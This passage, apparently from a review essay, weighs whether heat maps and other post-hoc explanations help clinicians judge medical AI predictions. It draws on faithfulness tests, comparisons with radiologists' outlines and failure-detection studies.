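Hatherley and colleagues have a better argument for inexact explanations, which they take from Páez. Scientists understand the world partly through models and idealisations that are literally false. An engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a collapsed bridge is using a false theory, but can still find out why the bridge fell. A subway map distorts the distances between stations and the course of the tunnels, which makes it easier for passengers to find their way, but it must still show the correct number of lines, stations and intersections. Páez calls such representations "true enough", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, meaning that they depart from the truth only in ways that don't matter for their purpose.

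This argument at least sets a standard that an explanation can fail to meet. A coarse heat map may be true enough for a developer checking whether the network responds to the corner of the film, but not for a doctor who wants to know whether it detected consolidation or fluid from heart failure, because both can produce the same patch. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) calls the idea of an explanation without a purpose the most important misconception in the field. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, propose a context-sensitive framework for medical AI.

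The engineer also knows how large the error is. For a lorry crossing the bridge at 30 metres per second, Newton's laws differ from Einstein's by less than one part in a trillion. Heat maps come with no such error estimate. Páez agrees with Mittelstadt and colleagues that users must know where an approximation is reliable and where it fails, and that the approximation may mislead them otherwise. Cinà and colleagues mention work on estimating the uncertainty of SHAP values, which would meet part of this requirement.

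Páez defends some post-hoc explanations, but his argument counts against heat maps. He distinguishes functional understanding, which means knowing how a model's outputs vary with its inputs, from understanding how the model works inside. He classes LIME and saliency maps as tools for functional understanding, and writes that to aim only for this is "to embrace the black box" and trust it like an oracle. A model that has been reliable so far may fail when new patients differ from those in its training data, and functional understanding does little to help clinicians foresee this. Páez would rather approximate the black box with a simpler model, such as a decision tree, that shows how the parts of the decision depend on one another. He admits that even these models can give false assurances of comprehensibility.

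Hatherley and colleagues claim only that post-hoc explanations improve functional understanding. They use Páez's argument that explanations may be false, but he finds functional understanding insufficient. Their position is consistent if functional understanding is all that a clinician needs.

Post-hoc explanations also involve a trade-off between accuracy and ease of use. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of tools for spotting fake reviews, describes two extremes, faithful explanations that nobody can use and friendly stories "weakly tethered" to what the model did. Cinà and colleagues see this as an ordinary case of competing objectives, much as health systems have to both cut costs and keep people alive, and nobody proposes dropping either goal. But their comparison assumes that some explanations are both simple enough to use and faithful enough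 to trust, which critics doubt is true of heat maps.

### Predicting what the model will do

People who understand a system can usually predict how it will behave. Hatherley and colleagues argue that a doctor who can predict how changing a model's input would change its output has some causal understanding of the model. Such a doctor can better decide how much weight to give the model's advice and better explain that decision to a patient.

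Their evidence comes from Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, who ran experiments on two tasks outside medicine. In one, 782 participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 participants predicted whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area. Each participant judged 32 cases, first alone and then again after seeing a model's prediction, and afterwards answered questions that tested how well they understood the model. Some participants saw only the predictions, while others also saw one of four explanations:

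| Explanation | What it tells the user |
|---|---|
| Feature importance | Which features matter most to the model overall |
| Feature contribution | How much each feature raised or lowered this prediction |
| Nearest neighbours | Which known cases most resemble this one |
| Counterfactual | What would have to differ for the prediction to change |

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin tested whether explanations met three aims: improving people's understanding of the model, helping them recognise when it was uncertain, and helping them trust it to the right degree. The results differed between a task about reoffending and one about forests. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about reoffending, and on that task feature contributions met more of the aims than the other explanations did. Counterfactuals, which supposedly resemble the way people explain their decisions,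 did not seem to help people match their trust to the model's accuracy. On the forest task, many of the explanations met none of the aims.

Clinicians know a great deal about medicine, so the reoffending task is the fairer comparison. But the explanation that did best on that task listed named features with their contributions, much as SHAP does for a patient record. None of the study's four explanations was a heat map, so it provides little support for the most common type of explanation in medical imaging.

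Critics can also question whether being able to predict a model's output helps anyone use the model. Researchers often ask participants to guess the output as a convenient substitute for making a real decision. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that results on these tasks did not predict results on actual decisions. A doctor may learn that Carriero and colleagues' kidney model always gives insulin users a higher risk, and still not know whether to believe it for the next patient. For evidence on actual decisions, Hatherley and colleagues rely on an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists were more accurate with heat maps than with predictions alone.

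Páez agrees that understanding involves answering "what if" questions. Someone who knows only that greenhouse gases warm the earth cannot say what a volcanic eruption the size of Krakatoa would do to the climate. But he does not think people learn to answer such questions by trying a few inputs and watching the outputs, because generalisations from so few cases have "a very weak inductive base". A doctor who has seen three patients' scores rise with their blood glucose has learned something about the model, but has little basis for predicting the fourth patient's score.

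### Images and patient records

Cinà and colleagues hold that Ghassemi and colleagues' objection to explanations for individual patients applies mostly to images, because a single pixel means nothing, while a doctor with a patient record can at least ask about a value such as glucose.

An invented example shows what named entries add. A 58-year-old woman is about to have bowel surgery. A model puts her risk of a wound infection at 20%, compared with 8% for a typical patient with normal glucose and weight. SHAP divides the difference among the entries in her record:

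| Entry | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Typical patient | | 8% |
| Glucose | 14.2 mmol/L (high) | +9 points |
| Body mass index (BMI) | 37 (high) | +5 points |
| Age | 58 | +1 point |
| Taking antibiotics | Yes | −3 points |
| **Prediction** | | **20%** |

The glucose reading surprises the surgeon because the patient has never had diabetes. A nurse had taken the blood from the arm with a glucose drip, and a second sample from the other arm is normal. The 20% figure alone would not have led the surgeon to the mistake. A heat map could not have done so as directly as the glucose reading did, because a red patch doesn't identify a measurement to repeat.

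The surgeon might now subtract 9 points and put the risk at 11%. That estimate could be badly wrong. Suppose the model adds 4 points for high glucose, nothing for a high BMI alone, and another 10 when a patient has both. SHAP splits those 10 points equally, which gives the 9 and the 5 in the table. With normal glucose, the patient's risk would fall by all 14 points, to 6%. The surgeon can find this out only by running the model again.

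Even if the first sample was correct, the surgeon cannot tell from the 9 points whether lowering the patient's glucose would prevent an infection. Cinà and colleagues accept that an explanation has a causal meaning only if the model is causal. The surgeon may know what an entry means without knowing why it counts in the model. In Carriero and colleagues' simulation, insulin stood in for diabetes, even though its meaning was as clear as that of glucose. The 3 points for antibiotics are also ambiguous, because the drug may prevent infections or nurses may watch patients on antibiotics more closely.

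A list of features also leaves out anything the record doesn't contain as a single entry. Theunissen and Browning return to the network that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death. They argue that a typical feature ranking would not have helped the puzzled doctors, because it would only have listed asthma, correctly, as the most predictive feature. The lower risk came from the more aggressive care these patients received. That care had no single entry in the record because it consisted of many factors, each of which predicted little on its own.

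Cinà and colleagues suggest that a clinician may reasonably distrust a prediction when the explanation shows that the model treats a worrying lab result as harmless. Such distrust is often sensible, although it would have misled a doctor who used the kidney model. They add that an explanation is only one of several pieces of information, and that doctors already weigh conflicting tests, such as a scan that suggests an infection and blood markers that don't. But while a doctor can look up how often a blood marker misses an infection, there is usually no such figure for how often an explanation misdescribes a prediction.

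### What clinicians should know about the system

The surgeon still needs to know some things about the system as a whole. Theunissen and Browning call this information an institutional explanation. It covers what the designers wanted the system to do, how doctors took part in the design, where it works and where it doesn't, and when someone will next check it. For example, a dermatologist can know without a heat map that a melanoma detector learned mainly from pictures of light-skinned people and is probably less reliable on darker skin. That is a good reason to use the detector for some patients and be wary of it for others.

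Hatherley and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of explanation. They grant, at least for argument's sake, that a post-hoc explanation cannot justify the model's output, but argue that it can still be part of the evidence for the clinician's decision, along with information about the system's reliability, training data and known weak points. Suppose the surgeon knows that about one in five earlier patients with a score of 20% developed an infection. This is a reason to act on the score, and the SHAP table gives the surgeon a chance to notice an error in this patient's record. The surgeon's precautions would still be reasonable if the patient recovered without an infection.

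Theunissen and Browning think that very little of this justification comes from the post-hoc explanation. They argue that neither accuracy scores nor heat maps can "bear the weight" of making AI a reliable tool, and that clinicians find post-hoc explanations useful because they already consider the system reliable, "not vice-versa". They support combining post-hoc explanations with institutional ones, but give priority to the institutional ones.

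They also report the experience of a friend who had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy when a system predicted that another round would significantly lower the risk of her cancer returning. The staff pressed her to accept it, but could not tell her how the system had learned, which cancers it was most reliable on, what factors it used or when anyone had last evaluated it. A post-hoc explanation could have helped with the factors, but not with the other three questions. She also had to weigh the prediction against how miserable another round would make her, which no account of the model could do for her.

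### Validation as well as explanation

London would put the effort into validation rather than explanation. Cinà and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because developers should validate every model thoroughly and can decide separately whether it needs an explanation. Software that speeds up scan reconstruction may not need one, but a tool that predicts complications may need one if clinicians have to assess the reasons behind the risk.

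They also argue that explanations can make up for some weaknesses of clinical trials. Trials are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients, and can quickly go out of date. If an explanation shows that a model relies on something clinically absurd, developers can drop the model before anyone pays for a trial. Explanations can also suggest which characteristics researchers should balance between the groups in a trial. Once a hospital uses the model, clinicians can report strange explanations, which may help auditors.

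Many critics, including Ghassemi and colleagues, already accept explanations as an aid to development, which weakens this reply. Explanations also can't replace tests under real conditions. Theunissen and Browning describe a Google system that detected diabetic eye disease with about 90% accuracy on sharp, well-lit images. In clinics, where many images were blurred, dark or off-centre, it was far less effective and sometimes could not read them at all. A heat map would not have given the nurses what they needed, which was a system that worked with their images.

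Screening models by how sensible their explanations look carries its own risk. Radical mastectomy looked sensible until trials tested it. A committee that rejected every model with an implausible explanation would have rejected Carriero and colleagues' kidney model because of its result for age, even though the model predicted well. An odd explanation is a good reason to investigate a model before a trial rather than discard it unexamined.

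If validation comes first, it should also cover the explanations. A heat map can change a clinician's decision for better or worse. Researchers can test this by giving some clinicians the prediction alone and others the prediction with the map.

### Training, several explanations and judging first

Defenders also think that hospitals can reduce the risk of false reassurance. Cinà and colleagues put most of their hope in training. They point out that many researchers misunderstand p-values, but they don't think this is a good reason to abandon significance tests. European rules already regulate how people learn to use medical devices. But researchers get p-values wrong even though these have an exact definition that a teacher can explain. A course on heat maps could teach doctors that a red patch marks a place in the image and doesn't identify a disease. Doctors who learned this would be safer,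 but they would find most maps less reassuring.

Cinà and colleagues also want methods that correct explanations for bias, and they cite an earlier paper that Cinà co-wrote, *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (2023). Hatherley and colleagues suggest reducing biases in local explanations with "just train twice", a method that trains a model, finds the cases it gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on those cases.

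Hatherley and colleagues' next remedy is to combine several explanations into one. How much this helps depends on whether the methods make the same mistakes. Suppose three methods each highlight the wrong area for 20% of patients. If their errors are independent, a majority vote will be wrong for only about 10%. If all three fail for the same reason, such as a tendency to highlight edges, the vote will still be wrong for 20%, and the methods' agreement will make the error look more credible.

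Hatherley and colleagues also suggest showing clinicians several explanations or recommendations side by side, so that they have to think instead of deferring to the machine. This could work well when the explanations clearly conflict, but a doctor who already suspects pneumonia can pick the explanation that fits that diagnosis.

Making clinicians judge the case before they see the system's advice, or at least making them wait, is the most direct remedy for automation bias. Hatherley and colleagues give thirty seconds as an example, which would add 50 minutes to a list of 100 X-rays. Judging first gives the doctor an independent opinion to compare with the model's. It does less about confirmation bias and could make it worse, since a doctor who has just written "pneumonia" has more reason to read a red patch on a heat map as agreement. Wang and Yin's participants all judged first, and many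 explanations still failed on the forest task. The remedy also works without any explanation, so although it can make a heat map less dangerous, it isn't a reason to show one.

Hatherley and colleagues want hospitals to introduce AI in a way they can reverse. Then, if doctors do worse with the maps, a hospital could switch off the maps and keep the predictions.

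## Whether saliency maps show what the model used

Researchers can test only indirectly whether a heat map shows what the network relied on, since nobody knows that independently. They change the network's weights, the pixels or the training run, and see whether the map or the network's score changes accordingly. Many also compare the maps with radiologists' outlines of the disease. Each of these tests can mislead, and their results often disagree.

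### Scrambling the weights

A network's weights hold everything it has learned. If a researcher replaces them all with random numbers, the network can no longer tell a healthy lung from a diseased one, so a map of what it learned should change completely. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran this test on a network trained on everyday photographs and on smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They randomized the layers one after another, starting nearest the output, and compared each new map with the original.

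Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed when the weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by Grad-CAM's, did too. Integrated gradients was harder to judge. Its pattern of positive and negative values disappeared almost at once, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph. The method multiplies gradients by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so the picture stays visible even when the gradients are meaningless.

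The team also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence. In a medical example, Adebayo and colleagues say that if a map stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

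They then compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a model. Some of the saliency maps looked strikingly similar to that output. The edges also fell on features that seemed relevant to the label, and the team warns that confirmation bias can lead a viewer to mistake them for an explanation.

A useless map can also pass this test. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that pure noise gets close to the best possible score, because two noise maps never resemble each other. They also showed that a faithful map may keep some of its structure when the weights are randomized. If the early layers don't respond to a lake's smooth surface, later layers can't either, whether their weights are trained or random, so the lake should stay dark in both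 maps. Guided Backpropagation, which does so badly on this test, beat plain gradients and integrated gradients when they blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output.

So the test is a poor way to rank methods, but still a good way to catch a map that ignores the model. This is especially true when the tester scrambles every layer, because the lake argument only works while the early layers keep their trained weights. Binder and colleagues don't dispute that a good map should depend on the weights.

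Developers still use methods that fail this test. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports that after scrambling only the final classifier, LayerCAM's maps had a correlation of 0.920 with the originals, and Eigen-CAM's had a correlation of 1.000. Eigen-CAM's maps couldn't have changed, because the method summarises the strongest pattern in the feature maps and never uses the class score. A doctor would therefore see the same picture beside "pneumonia" as beside "heart failure".

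### Deleting the highlighted pixels

A more direct test is to remove what the map highlights and run the model again. Suppose a model gives an X-ray a pneumonia score of 0.90. Covering the tenth of the image that the map highlights most brightly lowers the score to 0.40, while covering a random tenth lowers it only to 0.85. The highlighted pixels evidently affect the model's score more than randomly chosen ones do.

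Suppose the tester covers the pixels with black squares, and the network was never trained on X-rays that contain them. Covering a random tenth of the pixels might then lower the score to 0.45 simply because the image is so unlike the training images, and the map would seem hardly better than chance.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much this matters. They trained a model to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and tested seven kinds of saliency map on 116 scans. The model was a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and learns how much each patch should draw on the others. Poolpol and colleagues deleted patches from the most to the least important and averaged the model's confidence over the whole process. A low average means that confidence fell early, as it should if the map is faithful.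 They repeated this with four ways of deleting a patch:

| Order of deletion | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Patch left out of the computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

When the deletion test blacks out patches, even the best map barely beats a random order. When the transformer leaves the patches out entirely, Grad-CAM beats random by a wide margin, and HiResCAM goes from slightly worse than random to clearly better. A vendor and a critic could therefore each run a deletion test on this model in good faith and report opposite conclusions about HiResCAM.

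Only transformers can leave a patch out like this. For a convolutional network such as CheXNet, the tester has to replace the removed pixels with something. Poolpol and colleagues mention an older solution by Hooker and colleagues, who removed the highlighted pixels and then retrained the network on the altered images, so that missing pixels were part of its training data. Several saliency methods did about as well as random deletion. But retraining produces a new network, so this method doesn't test the one a hospital has bought.

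The shape of a saliency map also affects its score on a deletion test. *SVD-Fusion CAM* describes a finely detailed map that scored worse than most of its rivals on medical images. Deleting its top pixels left scattered gaps, which damage an image less than one solid hole does. Blurriness can therefore help a map score better.

One result from the MRI study counts against the critics. Rudin's complaint about the husky and the flute was that maps for different labels look alike. But when Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three diagnoses, its score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the 0.512 of random deletion. This suggests that the maps for different diagnoses differed in ways relevant to the model's predictions, although the averaged version also treated negative evidence differently, so averaging may not explain the whole change. The model was right on only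 57% of the scans, and Poolpol and colleagues don't know whether their ranking of methods would hold for a more accurate one.

They also found that a map's appearance was a poor guide to its deletion score. In a malignant example, all the maps for that diagnosis highlighted the lesion, but the methods' deletion scores differed a lot. In an example without a lesion, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout produced noticeably different maps but had nearly equal scores.

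### Retraining the model

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on two public collections of chest X-rays, one of 10,675 images for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and one of 14,863 for pneumonia. They checked whether scrambling the network's weights changed the maps, whether the maps matched radiologists' markings, and whether a second network trained on the same images gave the same maps. Every method failed at least one test.

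The retraining test trained the same type of network twice, from different random starting points, and compared the resulting maps. The two pneumothorax models were about equally accurate. A structural similarity index measured how closely the maps matched, from 0 for unrelated images to 1 for identical ones. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, scored 0.176. XRAI, which builds its map out of whole regions, scored highest at 0.643. Grad-CAM scored below 0.5 on pneumothorax but not on pneumonia.

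Maps with low similarity can still be faithful, because two equally accurate networks may rely on different features, in which case their maps should differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the maps don't have to match. But the differences are still awkward for clinicians, because a vendor could retrain its model, report the same accuracy, and leave the hospital with different explanations for the same X-rays.

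XRAI shows why good results on some of these tests can mean little. It was the best of the eight methods at finding the disease and the most consistent between models, but it failed the scrambling test on both collections. On pneumothorax, its maps from a fully random network had a similarity of 0.814 to the originals, higher than the average of 0.631 between its maps for different patients. Much of what makes an XRAI map look stable and sensible must therefore come from the X-ray, not from anything the model learned. Grad-CAM passed the scrambling test for both diseases, but by only 0.005 on pneumothorax.

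### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Arun and colleagues scored each saliency map on how well it ranked the pixels inside the radiologists' markings above the rest, with 1 as a perfect score. They also averaged all the markings in the training and validation images and scored that average as a single map for every patient. On pneumonia, the average map scored 0.465, higher than every saliency method except XRAI, which scored 0.519. RetinaNet, a network trained to draw boxes around disease, scored 0.596.

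A doctor would learn nothing about a patient from a heat map that is the same for every patient. Yet such a map would often highlight the right place, because pneumonia tends to appear in the same parts of the lung. Overlap scores for heat maps therefore mean little unless they are compared with the score of a fixed map.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) made the most thorough comparison with radiologists in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. They tested seven methods on ten findings, including fluid around the lung, an enlarged heart, and tubes and other devices. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. To measure how well experts agree with each other, a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. For each combination of method and network type, the team trained 30 networks and pooled them.

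Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods. According to the preprint, its overlap with the reference outlines was 26.6% lower on average than the radiologists', and its brightest point landed inside the outline 29.4% less often. The team counted only X-rays on which the model had correctly found the disease, so wrong predictions don't explain the gap. Chapagai and colleagues later found a similar gap. Grad-CAM's brightest point was inside the outline for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists' point.

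The results varied widely between findings. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions, which are often small, but 56.1% higher for consolidation. It was also higher for collapsed lung tissue. The maps were worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Saporta and colleagues suspect that the maps' coarse grid is the cause. In their networks it was 14 by 14 cells for an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide. The maps also tended to fit better when the model was more confident, although the correlation across all findings was weak (0.285).

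*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in October 2022. Harvard Medical School wrote in its announcement, *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, that tools using heat maps "consistently underperformed in image assessment". This goes further than the study, which measured how well the maps located a disease, not how well the models diagnosed it.

### A bad map or a bad model

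Given one X-ray with a tube or other device and one without, the models would rank the one with the device higher about 97% of the time. But Grad-CAM's brightest point landed on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Perhaps the network did detect the tube, and the map is wrong because Grad-CAM spread the tube's thin line over a few large cells. Or perhaps the map is accurate, and the network is unreliable because it responded to something else that very ill patients have in common.

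Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult, if not impossible, to know from the location scores alone which explanation is right. In their "nightmare scenario," a hospital rejects a good model because of a bad map. Critics have more reason to fear the reverse, where a map marks the disease although the model relied on something else. The unchanging map for pneumonia often marks the disease without any model behind it, which shows that this can easily happen.

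To find out which it is, a tester has to measure separately whether the model uses signs of the disease and whether the map shows what the model uses. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, November 2026) measured both in mammograms. It examined whether maps locate cancer less well in dense breasts, where white tissue can hide a white tumour. It used 1,345 images of breasts with cancer, three types of network, and maps from Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion.

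Jaheen first corrected for chance. A large lesion in a small breast is easy to hit by luck, so the study compared the amount of heat per pixel inside the lesion with the amount per pixel in the rest of the breast:

score = log₂(heat per pixel inside ÷ heat per pixel outside)

If a lesion covers 2% of the breast and receives 8% of the heat, its pixels are on average about 4.3 times as hot as the others, and the score is about 2.1 bits. Each extra bit doubles this ratio. The score would be 0 if the lesion covered 8% of the breast, because a uniform map would also give it 8% of the heat.

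Grad-CAM's brightest point landed on or within 5 millimetres of the cancer in 58% of the images of non-dense breasts but only 44% of the dense ones. Luck doesn't explain the difference, since a random point would have hit slightly *more* often in dense breasts. The heat scores were also lower there for every method. But dense breasts had different cancers. About 59% of their lesions were calcifications, clusters of tiny calcium specks, compared with 32% in the other group, and the maps scored much worse on calcifications than on solid lumps. Jaheen therefore adjusted for the type and size of the lesion and several other differences:

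| Method | Gap between dense and non-dense breasts (bits) | Gap after adjustment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −1.27 | −0.56 |

Only occlusion's adjusted gap was statistically significant. That gap came mostly from one of the three types of network, and when Jaheen let the adjustment differ between methods, it shrank to −0.24 and was no longer significant.

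The adjustment may also remove part of density's real effect. If dense tissue hides lumps, more of the cancers that radiologists find there will be calcifications, so density itself changes the mix. Women with dense breasts got worse maps whatever the cause, and Grad-CAM's gap was still −0.51 bits when Jaheen adjusted only for factors that density could not have caused.

Jaheen tested the models themselves by filling in each cancer with tissue copied from its surroundings and measuring how far the malignancy score fell. Filling in any part of an image can lower the score, so Jaheen also filled in up to five areas of the same shape elsewhere in the breast and subtracted the average drop. In dense breasts, the models were less accurate and relied less on the cancer. They still relied less on it after adjustment, although the adjusted difference only just reached significance.

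Jaheen tested the maps by removing the hottest pixels first and the coolest first, in separate runs. Removing the hottest first lowered the score more in 94% to 99% of the images. This test is easy to pass, since the coolest pixels may be empty fat, but the result shows that the maps contained information about the model. The gap between dense and non-dense breasts disappeared when Jaheen gave the networks random weights. Part of the gap therefore seems to arise because the networks used the cancers in dense breasts less, and the maps accurately showed this as weaker heat.

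The images were digitised films from one collection, and all showed a lesion that a radiologist had found. The results may not apply to modern digital screening, where dense tissue hides some cancers completely.

### Testing a particular product

The critics' first claim was that a post-hoc explanation only approximates the model, but Guided Backpropagation and Eigen-CAM don't do even that. Guided Backpropagation's maps barely change with what a network has learned, and Eigen-CAM's don't depend on the diagnosis, so neither should appear next to a prediction. Grad-CAM has a much better record. Its maps change when the weights change, and in both of the 2026 breast studies they marked pixels that affected the model's output. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and often miss the disease, but these studies don't support the stronger view that the maps are unrelated to how the model reached its prediction.

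Using Grad-CAM is not enough to show that a vendor's saliency maps are faithful, because test results changed with the disease, the network and even the colour of the patches. Few developers test their own maps thoroughly. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a 2026 systematic review, found 14 studies, of which five judged only whether the explanations looked sensible and just two tested them on outside data.

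The most informative test of a given product would be a version of Jaheen's, run on the exact model for sale and on X-rays from the hospital that wants to buy it. The tester replaces the highlighted area with realistic tissue and compares the drop in the score with the drop from replacing areas of the same size elsewhere in the lungs. The sample has to include wrong predictions. The tester then repeats the procedure with a fixed map of where the disease usually appears. If the product's maps do no better than the fixed one, doctors can't learn anything about the individual patient from them. If they do better, the hospital can tell its doctors how often the highlighted area drove the score, a figure similar to the error rates they already have for blood tests.

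Even a good result would show only that the location mattered, not whether the model had responded to haze in the lung or to a monitoring wire lying across it.

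## Whether a map can show that one prediction is wrong

The usual reason for showing a heat map beside a prediction is that a clinician will notice when the map highlights the wrong part of the image. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading arm and shoulder X-rays, says the map is meant to let participants determine whether the AI's answer relates to the appropriate part of the image. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a radiologist says that a chest X-ray heat map boosts confidence "because I can see what it saw".

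A map can show that a prediction is wrong only if maps for wrong predictions look different from maps for right ones. *TrustNet*, which presents a model for detecting strokes on CT scans, reports that they do. The maps highlighted the stroke when the model was right, and unimportant regions when it detected a stroke that wasn't there. But this finding is based on six images. Chapagai and colleagues looked for the same kind of difference across hundreds of thousands of decisions.

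### Ranking predictions by how likely they are to be right

Computer scientists call this problem failure detection. A program scores every prediction without knowing the correct answer, and the hospital sends the low-scoring predictions to a human. A good score ranks correct predictions above wrong ones.

The standard measure for failure detection is the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct flag has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. If three correct flags score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong flags score 0.6 and 0.3, the correct flag scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and anything below 0.5 means that wrong flags tend to score higher than correct ones.

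An overconfident model's confidence scores can still be good for identifying which of its predictions to doubt, because only the order of the scores matters. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) simulated two models that made identical predictions. One had accurate confidence, while the other was never less than 90% confident. Both had an AUROC of 0.82 because they ranked the cases in the same order.

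The model's own confidence is the obvious score for detecting a wrong prediction, and it is hard to beat. Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine scores on six collections of medical images, and none of the more advanced ones consistently did better than plain confidence. Jaeger, Lüth and Klein (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, covered a wider range of causes of failure and also found a simple confidence score the best overall. Since every classifier already produces a confidence score, a heat map needs to give the clinician information that the score doesn't.

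### Two models at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues trained the convolutional network described earlier and a vision transformer on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They tested both models on 21,834 other X-rays from the same hospital, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each combination of an X-ray and a finding counts as one decision, which gives 303,768 decisions per model. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the model and the site, so there were many errors to detect.

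To compare so many maps, the team reduced each one to a single number, its anatomical enrichment:

enrichment = share of the map's weight inside the chest region ÷ share of the image that the region covers

If 80% of a map's weight falls inside a chest region that covers 50% of the image, the enrichment is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A map that spreads its weight evenly over the image scores 1. Hospitals frame the chest differently, and without the division, a tightly cropped X-ray would score high even if the map's weight were spread evenly. Software outlined the lungs and heart, and the team widened the outline slightly to include the corners where fluid collects. On average, at least 96% of the area that radiologists had marked as diseased lay inside the widened region.

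The team fixed three hypotheses before the analysis. They expected that maps for the same finding would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital, that wrong flags would have lower enrichment than correct ones, and that adding enrichment to the model's confidence would improve failure detection at the new hospitals.

The maps shifted between hospitals. For the convolutional network, enrichment fell for five of the six findings that the team could compare at Stanford, and for four of ten in Hanoi. For the transformer, the maps in Hanoi became less concentrated for four findings and more concentrated for two. A hospital could use such shifts as a sign that something about its images is unusual, but it couldn't tell from them whether the predictions have got worse.

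### Confidence against enrichment

The AUROCs for flagged findings give the main result. Enrichment here comes from Grad-CAM maps:

| Site | Convolutional network, confidence | Convolutional network, enrichment | Transformer, confidence | Transformer, enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH (training hospital) | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.660 | 0.524 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.656 | 0.536 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.681 | 0.522 |

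Confidence is a modest signal of whether a flag is correct. Even at its best, when a correct flag is paired with a wrong one, the wrong flag has the higher confidence almost a third of the time. Enrichment is weaker, and is close to chance in five of its six cells. For the convolutional network, median enrichment was almost the same for correct and wrong flags, between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site. The critics' argument about unearned confidence depended on how much real maps differ between correct and wrong flags, and the maps barely differ in enrichment.

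The exception is Hanoi, where the convolutional network's correct flags tended to have higher enrichment than its incorrect ones. LIME and SHAP showed a difference in the same direction on a smaller sample, so the effect isn't specific to Grad-CAM. Much of it probably comes from the mix of findings.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose every map for an enlarged heart has an enrichment of 1.9 and every map for infiltration, a vague term for haze in the lung, has 1.4. A hospital gets 100 flags of each, and 60 of the heart flags and 30 of the infiltration flags are correct. Enrichment then has an AUROC of 0.65, although it cannot distinguish a correct heart flag from a wrong one. At another hospital, the maps are the same but 30 of the heart flags and 60 of the infiltration flags are correct, so the AUROC falls to 0.35.

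The real data look much the same. When the team compared flags for the same finding at the same site, enrichment beat chance in only 3 of 20 comparisons for the convolutional network and none of 23 for the transformer. Confidence beat chance in 14 of the 20 and 18 of the 23. A doctor looking at one patient's map already knows which finding the model flagged, so the comparison within a finding is the one that matters to them.

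### Adding the map to the confidence

A weak signal can be useful if it catches errors that a stronger one misses. The team therefore built an error detector from the model's confidence and a stability check, which measures how much the output changes when the X-ray is flipped left to right. They fitted it on half of the NIH test patients, with and without enrichment, and tested both versions on the other half and at the new sites.

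Enrichment made almost no difference. For the transformer, the AUROC rose by less than 0.005 at every site. For the convolutional network, it rose by 0.002 at NIH but fell by 0.009 at Stanford and 0.023 in Hanoi. The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site.

The loss in Hanoi occurred because the relation between map concentration and error was reversed there. At NIH, among flags with similar confidence and stability, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector gave enrichment a small negative weight (−0.071). When the team refitted the detector on Hanoi cases, enrichment got a weight of +0.348. The NIH detector had therefore been lowering its reliability estimates for Hanoi flags that were more likely to be right.

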